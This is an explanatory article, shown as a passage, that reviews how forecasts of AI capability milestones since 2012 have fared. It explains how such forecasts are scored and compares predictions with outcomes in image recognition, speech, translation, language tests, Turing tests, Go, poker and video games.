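# How forecasts of AI capability milestones have fared since 2012

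## What counts as a forecast of AI capability, and how it is scored

A forecast of AI capability is a statement about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some date. Researchers, professional forecasters, online crowds and company executives have made many of them since 2012, about subjects from test scores to folding laundry. Many of those dates have now passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened. Doing this fairly takes some care, because forecasts can miss in several ways and some misses are not the forecaster's fault.

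The record starts in 2012 because of deep learning, the method behind nearly all the AI systems relevant here. A deep-learning system is a neural network, made of many layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it by feeding it examples, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusting the weights layer by layer, from the last back to the first, to reduce the error. The historian Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that this procedure was already in use in the 1980s, but neural networks could not consistently beat other methods until the web supplied far more training data and graphics chips supplied cheap computation. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto combined these elements in AlexNet, a network that recognised the contents of photographs better than its competitors. Almost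 none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards. Forecasts from 2012 onward have therefore mostly been tested against one broad family of methods, which makes their errors easier to compare.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast must give a date and either a probability for a defined event or a probability distribution over the possible values of a defined quantity. "AI will soon write good software" can't be scored because it gives no date or probability and doesn't define "good software."

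The first of these causes the most trouble. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores its users' probability forecasts, says in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* that an author should define every term, state the date in the text, name a source that will settle the answer and provide for edge cases. The guidelines also include a test from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant could give the question a definite answer. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly on this test because people have no agreed way to tell a goal the creators supplied from one they didn't. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, cites "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a term with too many meanings. It also warns of trivial pathways, which are ways to satisfy a question's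 wording without the achievement its author had in mind.

Vague wording lets forecasters with opposed views each claim afterwards to have been more accurate, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out. The panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI forecasts that shows respondents the resolution criteria before they answer. Even so, its researchers had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because respondents misread it. On Metaculus, staff mark a question "ambiguous" if the facts stay unclear and "annulled" if the facts are clear but the question turns out to be defective. Neither kind receives a score, so the scored record leaves out some of the outcomes that are hardest to define or verify.

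### Test scores, feats and use

Forecasts of AI capability cover three different kinds of outcome. In legal contract drafting, for example, one forecaster might predict the best AI system's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with known answers. Another might predict when a panel of lawyers will judge an AI's drafts to be as good as a competent solicitor's. A third might predict what share of real contracts law firms will draft with AI in 2030. High benchmark scores, the panel's approval and widespread use could easily arrive years apart, and in any order.

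Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to settle, since someone only has to run the system and tally the results. Their weakness is that the tests differ from real work. Feats that people judge, such as translating as well as a fluent human, are closer to what most readers care about, which is why the blog Planned Obsolescence treats them separately from benchmark results. They are harder to settle because the judges have to agree on a standard and someone has to stage the trial. Real-world use depends on price, law, liability and habit as well as capability, so a forecaster can be right about the technology and badly wrong about its uptake.

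Survey designers try to separate capability from use. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. For their broadest questions they added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The definition is clear, but it makes a forecast hard to score if no laboratory attempts the task, because there is no event to date and the scorer has to judge what would have been possible.

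### Who forecasts, and how

Many of the oldest systematic forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of year and probability. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, while the other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average curve reached 50%. Fixed years consistently produce later dates, and since nobody knows which format is more accurate, the team gave both equal weight. The survey team acknowledges that the respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill at forecasting. The respondents'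 reward also did not depend on accuracy.

Selection and anchoring (the pull of whatever number a person sees first) are further problems with expert surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. Questioning the same people repeatedly may help, because it lets analysts separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP does this about once a month, polling experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. By late 2025, 339 experts had answered at least one survey. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the organisers also offer prizes for accuracy. Repeated polling does not remove selection, though. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of responding experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to direct resources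 to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of the experts invited. Correcting for this did not meaningfully change the overall results.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record. Most earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Others did well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. The questions were largely geopolitical, so it is unclear whether the skill carries over to AI, though the record of AI forecasts can help answer that. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) put 169 superforecasters and domain experts to work on the same questions, partly to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares both groups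 with educated members of the public and with two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend.

On Metaculus, any registered user can forecast a probability, or a distribution over a range of dates or values, and revise it until the question closes. The site publishes the median of these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, but hides it at first so that the earliest forecasts don't sway other users. Users build up a score from their forecasts rather than trading shares as they would in a prediction market, and some tournaments offer cash prizes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* used a survey with a narrower group of respondents, recruited mainly through one publisher's newsletter and posts on X. They tended to be junior and to expect advanced AI fairly soon.

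On a paid platform, a sponsor pays for forecasts on questions it chooses. The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt did this in 2021, when he ran a Hypermind contest on future benchmark scores. It was one of the few early attempts to get precise numerical forecasts on the subject.

Company leaders mostly make forecasts in interviews and essays. They seldom give a probability and often don't define the capability they are predicting. They may know of results that nobody outside the company has seen, but they also have products to sell and investors to keep. To score these forecasts, an analyst has to decide what the speaker committed to, and reasonable analysts will disagree.

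A few people bet their own money on their forecasts. The odds they accept indicate how likely they think they are to win, since a person who risks $100 to win $300 comes out ahead on average only if the chance of winning exceeds 25%. Bets can still be loosely worded. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on cultured meat that needed an arbiter because, five years later, it was unclear what it meant for a restaurant to "regularly sell" a dish.

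### Medians, intervals and calibration

A point forecast is a single number, such as "2030" or "60%", and lets a reader measure only the size of a miss. A probabilistic forecast also gives the forecaster's uncertainty, usually as percentiles. The forecaster thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the 25th percentile, and is equally likely to fall above or below the 50th, which is the median. A 90% credible interval commonly runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

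Suppose the best AI system today scores 20% on a benchmark, and two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict the best score a year from now. A year later, the best score is 52%.

| Forecaster | 5th percentile | 25th | Median | 75th | 95th | Where 52% lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 22% | 32% | 40% | 50% | 66% | about the 79th percentile |
| Ben | 35% | 38% | 40% | 42% | 45% | above the 99.9th percentile |

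Both medians were 12 points too low, so comparing only the medians would make the two forecasts look equally wrong. But Ana had allowed roughly a one-in-five chance of a score that high or higher. Her median missed, as medians nearly always do, but her forecast as a whole was reasonably good. Ben's forecast failed because, if his uncertainty followed a bell curve, he had put that chance below 1 in 10,000. He was wrong about how fast scores can move, or about how much he knew.

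One result can show that Ana's forecast was not badly wrong, but it cannot show that she is a good forecaster. Calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. Events to which a person gives 70% should happen about 70% of the time, and 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes a convenient check, which is to plot the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster at both ends, the intervals were too narrow, which is overconfidence; if they cluster in the middle, the intervals were too wide. A slope toward one end means bias. For benchmark scores, a cluster at the high percentiles means that the forecaster kept expecting too little progress. Calibration alone is easy, since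 anyone can give very wide intervals, so the aim is to be as precise as possible while staying calibrated.

It takes about a hundred resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, and even then the gap is only about twice the size of ordinary chance variation. The questions should also be independent, and Bosse and colleagues caution that forecasts are often correlated. This problem is acute in AI because one strong new model can raise scores on ten benchmarks in the same week, so a forecaster who did not expect it records ten misses for one mistake.

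The "median expert" forecast that LEAP reports is the median of the experts' individual median forecasts. The spread of those medians shows how much the experts disagree but not how uncertain each of them is, so a reader who treats it as a credible interval will misjudge how surprised the group should be by an outcome. Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast each account for about half of the total variation.

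### Log-odds, and why percentage points mislead

If one group gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 4%, their forecasts differ by only two percentage points, but the second group thinks the event is twice as likely. Log-odds show this relative difference more clearly. The log-odds of a probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1−*p*).

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Log score if the event happens |
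|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | −3.91 |
| 4% | 1 to 24 | −3.18 | −3.22 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 | −2.30 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 | −1.61 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 | −0.11 |

Going from 2% to 4% is a move of 0.71 on this scale, close to the 0.81 for going from 10% to 20%. Going from 50% to 52%, also two percentage points, is a move of only 0.08.

The last column holds the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Zero is perfect and lower is worse. The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* works through one that awards the probability placed on the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores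 0.72 on average under that rule, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecast does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

The log score for "yes" minus the log score for "no" equals the log-odds, so on both scales mistakes matter most near 0% and 100%. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the log score if the event happens and subtracts 2.3 if it does not. The main alternative, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so higher is worse. It barely separates the groups that said 2% and 4%, which score 0.96 and 0.92 when the event occurs. Metaculus prefers log scores because they are more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, where many forecasts of surprising AI feats fall.

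The log-odds scale also suits benchmark results, which are percentages too. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the remaining errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them and is almost four times as large in log-odds. But the scale can exaggerate differences between very small probabilities. The distance from 0.1% to 0.01% is as large as the distance from 50% to about 91%, though few people could say what evidence would make them choose one of those tiny numbers over the other.

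## Image recognition, speech, translation and language tests, from 2012

Deep learning first succeeded at tasks that most people find easy, such as naming what is in a photograph or transcribing speech. Few people had predicted when this would happen. Much of what is now said about expectations at the time comes from memory, often that of researchers whose side won the argument, so the few statements written down in advance deserve more weight.

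### Expectations before and after AlexNet

One of the few numerical forecasts on record comes from Andrej Karpathy, then a student and later a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy (2011), in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*, sorted 400 small pictures into ten categories and got about 94% right, while the best program managed about 80%. He thought programs would struggle to get much above 80%, though 85–90% might be possible. By 2015 the best program had reached 95%, with half the error rate implied by the top of his range, and he added a note calling his prediction "way off". He was guessing at a ceiling on accuracy and gave no date for reaching it.

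Our evidence of what most vision researchers expected comes from later recollections. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built AlexNet, added a prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* when a journal republished it in 2017. They recall that most vision researchers thought vision systems had to be designed by hand, and assumed that a network would never learn to classify objects in natural photographs from labelled examples alone. They cite a leading conference's rejection of a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. This is consistent with a sceptical field, but it includes no forecast from any particular sceptic.

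The contest that AlexNet won ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Each system then made five guesses, out of 1,000 categories, for each new photograph, and it was marked wrong if none of the five matched the label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the winning error rates up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the rest.

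| Year | Winning error rate | Share of the previous winner's errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 23% |

AlexNet's gain equals about four years of progress at the 2010–2011 pace. The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet didn't qualify. The error rate fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015. The 2012 result also carried over to harder tasks, such as finding every object in a picture and drawing a box around it, though some researchers had doubted at the time that it would. The winning score for that task, on the contest's 0-to-1 scale, rose from 0.23 in 2013 to 0.73 in 2017.

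Karpathy (2012) was still pessimistic within weeks of AlexNet's win. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* discusses a photograph in which Barack Obama secretly presses his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To see why it is funny, a viewer has to notice that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, know that a scale measures force, realise that the man can't see the foot, and guess that people are touchy about their weight. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with that task. He doubted that more data and a few more tricks would be enough, and suspected that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world.

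The essay gives no date or probability, so nobody can score "very, very far". Its guesses about method are easier to judge. Ten years later, DeepMind's Flamingo joined a language model to an image-recognition network and learned from pictures and text gathered from the web. Azerbayev (2023) used the Obama photograph from Karpathy's essay in a university lecture, *Flamingo*, to explain what such a system was for. Multimodal models now routinely explain visual jokes, and they learned to do so without bodies. The photograph is now a poor test, since explanations of it are all over the web. Karpathy was right, however, that naming objects was a long way from understanding a scene, and that finding training data in the right form would be a large part of the problem. Written language turned out to supply much of that data.

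### One man's error rate

The 5.1% error rate that most people cite for human performance on ImageNet is Karpathy's own. In 2014 Google won the ImageNet contest with its GoogLeNet network, and he wanted to know how a person would do. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the interface he built, which showed a photograph beside all 1,000 categories, with 13 examples of each. His labmates kept overlooking categories and got 13–15% wrong even after he cut the list to about 100. So he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, at about one a minute. He got 5.1% wrong, while GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same images wrong. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong.

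Russakovsky and colleagues, whose paper includes this experiment, predicted that people would "soon" need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best systems. Five months later, on 10 February 2015, Microsoft announced an error rate of 4.94% (Eckel, 2015, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*). This result came before that of ResNet, the winner of the 2015 contest, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits with passing the human figure first. Karpathy, who had himself measured the gap at under two percentage points, wrote that he was "astonished" by how quickly it closed.

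He also warned that human accuracy is a range that depends on effort and training, so the date of "human-level" image recognition depends on whose accuracy is the standard. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reported a median error of 19% for five people tested without training. Machines beat that in 2012, the second annotator in 2013 and Karpathy in 2015. He estimated that a team of dedicated labellers might get down to 3%, which the contest winner matched in 2016. He put the optimistic limit at about 2%, which no winner reached.

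A simple trend would have given a much later date. Extending the 2.4-point drop between the 2010 and 2011 results would have put the winner's error rate below 5.1% in about 2020. Assuming the same percentage reduction in errors every year would have given about 2029. Both dates are reconstructions that use a human error rate nobody had in 2011, so they don't count as anyone's mistakes. They do show that even a careful forecaster could have learned little from two data points.

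### Speech

*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared a Microsoft team's system with professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. On calls between strangers, the system's error rate was 5.8% and the transcribers' was 5.9%. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

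IBM disputed the human figures. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had three people transcribe the same test calls and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on calls between strangers and 6.8% on calls between friends and relatives, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's own system. By this standard, no system had reached parity. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on the strangers' calls in August 2017, so using IBM's human figure delays the date of parity on that set by less than a year. On calls between friends and relatives, the apparent parity had come mostly from a weak human baseline.

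Results were far worse outside these recordings. For *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through systems from five large companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In a 2018 research challenge that used recordings of dinner parties, the best entrants got nearly half the words wrong. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked about a harder milestone, transcribing speech in a variety of accents as well as a person can, and their median forecast was 2026. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judges that it was met in 2022, six years after Microsoft's parity claim.

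### Translation, and what "parity" commits anyone to

Microsoft made a similar claim in 2018 for news translated from Chinese to English. Bilingual raters scored machine and human translations one sentence at a time. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores.

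Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones, and varied how much text they saw. When the translators judged single sentences for accuracy, they chose the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they judged whole documents, they preferred the human version by 52% to 37%. A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice, for example, that it calls a company by a different name than the previous paragraph did. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that about half of the "Chinese" source text had originally been written in English. Translated prose tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translators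 did better than the machine.

Hassan and colleagues met the criterion they had set. But people who forecast that AI will translate "as well as a human" by some year usually mean any ordinary text, translated for a reader who wants the whole text to make sense. A parity claim covers one test set, one group of human translators and one way of rating. It also rests on a failure to find a difference, which is more likely with fewer ratings or less attentive raters. The same system could therefore justify a parity claim in 2018 while the forecast milestone stayed unmet for years. The 2016 survey's median date for translating as well as a fluent amateur was 2023, and Alexander still counted that milestone as unmet when he graded the list, about five years after Microsoft's announcement.

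### Winograd, GLUE and SuperGLUE

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposed testing programs with questions about ambiguous pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. People find such questions trivial, and the researchers thought that a program could hardly succeed at them without something we would call thinking. They did not predict when one would succeed. At a 2016 contest that offered $25,000 for 90% accuracy, the best entry scored 58%, not far above guessing.

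GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) each combined several language tasks into one average score. Their human baselines came from ordinary people with brief training.

| Test | First proposed or released | Human score | When machines got there | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | above 90% | 90% in 2019 | about 8 years |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | June 2019 | about 14 months |
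| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 | about 20 months |

The GLUE and SuperGLUE papers didn't give dates either, so we have to infer expectations from the tests themselves. SuperGLUE followed because GLUE had no room left to measure progress after a year, and it used tasks on which the best available system trailed people by about 20 points. A Google model closed all but one of those points within five months, although the last one took over a year. The choice of tasks suggests that SuperGLUE was meant to last longer, but that is weaker evidence than a written forecast.

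High scores on the Winograd test also failed to show whether machines had common sense, which its designers had wanted to know. Two of those designers, Davis and Morgenstern, concluded with Kocijan and other colleagues in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that language models had beaten the test without acquiring reliable common sense.

### Turing-test forecasts

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the test now named after him and predicted that in about fifty years a computer would converse by text well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling it from a person after five minutes. No computer had convincingly done this by 2000. In 2014 organisers in London announced that a chatbot had fooled 10 of 30 judges, which technically meets the 70% condition, but it did so by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps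 in knowledge.

The 2025 result is much stronger. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy, internet-savvy young person, and 36% without that instruction. Turing's forecast was too optimistic by about 25 years, or by about 14 if the chatbot of 2014 counts.

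In the best-known bet on the Turing test, made in 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass by the end of 2029. Each staked $10,000, so each presumably thought his own side more likely than not. Five-minute chats can't settle the bet, because it sets a harder test: three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine has to fool at least two judges and also rank as more human, on average, than enough of its human rivals. The two most popular Metaculus questions about general AI also require passing a Turing test, but Alexander notes that they add other conditions, such as playing video games or assembling a Lego set, so their dates are weak evidence of when a machine will pass on conversation alone.

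## Go, poker and video games, from 2014

Games have undisputed winners, so forecasts about them are easier to settle than forecasts about translation or conversation. The best-known case is Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In 2014 a leading Go programmer thought computers might need another ten years to beat the top professionals, but it took two. Experts disagreed with one another, and some came close, although people often cite this case as proof that experts underestimate AI.

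### Why chess methods failed at Go

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by search. A chess program lists its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, as far ahead as the computer allows. It then scores the resulting positions, largely by adding up the value of the pieces. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, written by Go programmers in 2014, explains why this method failed at Go. A chess player has about 40 possible moves at each turn, while a Go player can have more than 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 2.6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

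Scoring the positions was even harder. A queen is nearly always worth more than a pawn, but the value of a Go stone depends on the rest of the board and on whether the opponent will eventually capture it. Faster computers helped little without a good way to score positions. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, extra processing power barely improved Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

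Programmers then found a way to avoid judging positions directly. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program plays thousands of random games to the end from a position and uses the share it wins as the position's score. It spends more time on the moves that have done well so far. Programs improved quickly, and in 2009 one beat a top professional on a small board. By 2014 Crazy Stone, written by Rémi Coulom, had beaten a top professional on the full board with a head start of four stones, but progress had slowed.

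### Forecasts before AlphaGo

Coulom gave the ten-year estimate to *Wired* magazine in 2014, and added that he did not like to make predictions. Other people had also predicted when a computer would beat the best human players.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of Deep Blue | 2007 | within ten years | correct |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | 2011 | about four years | about a year too early |
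| Rémi Coulom | 2014 | perhaps ten years | about eight years too late |
| Nick Bostrom, a philosopher | 2014 | about a decade | about eight years too late |
| Michael Bowling, a poker AI researcher | 2015 | five years at most | correct |

Hsu was right about the date but expected the winning program to use brute-force search. Bowling's forecast is weaker evidence than the others because Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI progress, described the conversation it came from only after AlphaGo's first victory became public. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the programmers behind the IEEE Spectrum article, gave no date but said in 2014 that a computer might plausibly beat the grand masters soon. Ten years earlier, he had not expected that in his lifetime.

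When Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced their program in *AlphaGo*, they wrote that "experts predicted it would be at least another 10 years." Brundage knew of no careful attempt to collect expert opinion on the question. Toby Manning of the British Go Association remembered a general feeling among Go players that it would take about another ten years, but he too was speaking after the event.

### How AlphaGo worked

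AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. It kept Monte Carlo tree search but used neural networks to guide it. DeepMind built and used the system in four steps:

1. Engineers trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from games between strong human players. It learned to predict the human's next move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%.
2. Versions of this network played thousands of games against each other, and the training procedure strengthened the choices that led to wins.
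3. The engineers used games of this kind to train a "value network", which estimates from a position alone who will win. This supplied the scoring method that Go programs had lacked.
4. During a match, the policy network narrowed the search to promising moves, and the value network reduced the need to follow each line to the end. AlphaGo then played the move that had done best in the search.

AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 499 of 500 games against the best other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in private, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016 and arranged a match for March with Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

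### Who was surprised, and when

Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* that Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but thought the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. On the eve of the match he was less confident, saying, "I may lose a game if I make a human mistake" (Yoon, 2016, *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m.*). AlphaGo won 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

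Experts were divided before the match. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Schaeffer backed Lee Sedol, though he thought AlphaGo could beat the top players "within a year or two". Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50% chance. Online forecasters favoured AlphaGo, giving it a 65% chance on Good Judgment Open on the eve of the match and 64% on Metaculus. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February.

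The bigger surprise for these crowds had come in January 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. Metaculus users didn't know about that win when they began forecasting, in December 2015, whether an AI would beat a professional during 2016 (Adrian, 2015, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*). Their forecast rose from about 20% to 90% after the announcement. Even 20% was much less pessimistic than Coulom's estimate, since a steady 20% chance each year makes a win more likely than not within about three years.

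### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

Brundage argued in early 2016 that AlphaGo was impressive but less of a jump than it seemed. Its largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, while programs at a November 2014 event had run on two-core laptops. AlphaGo's strength ranged from amateur to professional depending on its hardware. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program. Facebook's program had gained two or three grades in a few months by using neural networks, so progress in the field was speeding up before AlphaGo was announced. Brundage thought a forecaster should have expected progress to beat the old trend once a large company made a serious attempt.

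Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more numerical case in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky. Go programs had improved by about one "stone" a year since 1980, a stone being the advantage of one extra stone at the start of a game. In 2012 they played at the level of a strong amateur. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui nearly four years later was four or five stones stronger, and Christiano attributed about one of those stones to extra computation. By this measure, AlphaGo was roughly on schedule.

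Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI progress to come in sudden jumps, suspected that someone had searched afterwards for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He thought going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous step. Christiano replied that the graph he was using predated AlphaGo's victories. The early part of that graph is unreliable, though, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, according to a warning cited in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

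The few people who extended the trend beforehand got very different answers. Yamashita got 2015. Bostrom assumed a gain of about one grade a year, much like Christiano's figure, but got about 2024. They had to estimate both the remaining gap and the rate of improvement. On Computer-go.info's scale, professional grades are close together, so a program that needs a four-stone handicap against a top professional is about three and a half grades behind. Improving by one grade a year from 2014, it would catch up in 2017 or 2018. This estimate is a reconstruction based on a scale published just after the Fan Hui result, but it suggests that Coulom was more pessimistic than the trend implied.

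Extending the line also assumes that something will keep progress going. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes the essayist Gwern, who pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search had stagnated and that programs using it alone still could not approach human champions in 2021. The trend continued because neural networks arrived. A forecaster in 2014 could not tell from the graph whether a new method would arrive in time and had to guess.

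AlphaGo's successors are harder to fit to the trend. Christiano first estimated that the 2017 version was about five years ahead of it. He then recalculated using Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. The 2017 version was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put the program 11 years ahead. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he settled on about ten years and agreed that this was "a lot bigger than 5".

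The concern about inflated ratings seems reasonable. In 2026 the South Korean player Shin Jinseo, given a two-stone handicap, won two of three games against KataGo, a leading Go program, as Lantz recounts in *go lives*. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best programs' lead over the best people is smaller than the ratings imply.

### Poker, Atari and StarCraft

Poker players, unlike Go players, have to deal with hidden information. They must consider what cards their opponents might hold, and bluff often enough to stay unpredictable but not so often that bluffing loses money. In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. In 2019 Pluribus beat professionals in six-player games. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had given 2019 as their median date for an AI good enough to win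 the World Series of Poker, and all three judges Alexander cites accepted that Pluribus was good enough. Pluribus did not play in a tournament, so a stricter judge could disagree.

Brundage also made forecasts about video games at the start of 2017, and Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored them himself.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on Atari games is 300–500% of a professional tester's | 80% | true (434%) |
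| AI clearly beats a professional tester at *Montezuma's Revenge* | 70% | false |
| Deep learning helps one of the top three programs in a StarCraft contest | 60% | false (fourth place) |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | true |

He got the Atari range by extending a line on a graph. But the system that scored 434% used far more computation than earlier ones, and his forecast would have failed without it, since the best result with an amount comparable to theirs was 223%. Over all 12 forecasts, his Brier score was 0.22, barely better than the 0.25 he would have gotten by answering 50% every time. He did best where he knew the field or could extend a trend, and worst where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a topic was.

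Brundage also gave a 50% chance that an AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. StarCraft is a war game in which players command dozens of units at once and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018, within the forecast's deadline, but the company did not announce it until January 2019. Later in 2019, AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active human players. This still fell short of the survey's milestone of beating the best human players, which had a median forecast date of 2020. In 2023, Alexander counted that milestone as unmet.

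### Angry Birds and Pokémon

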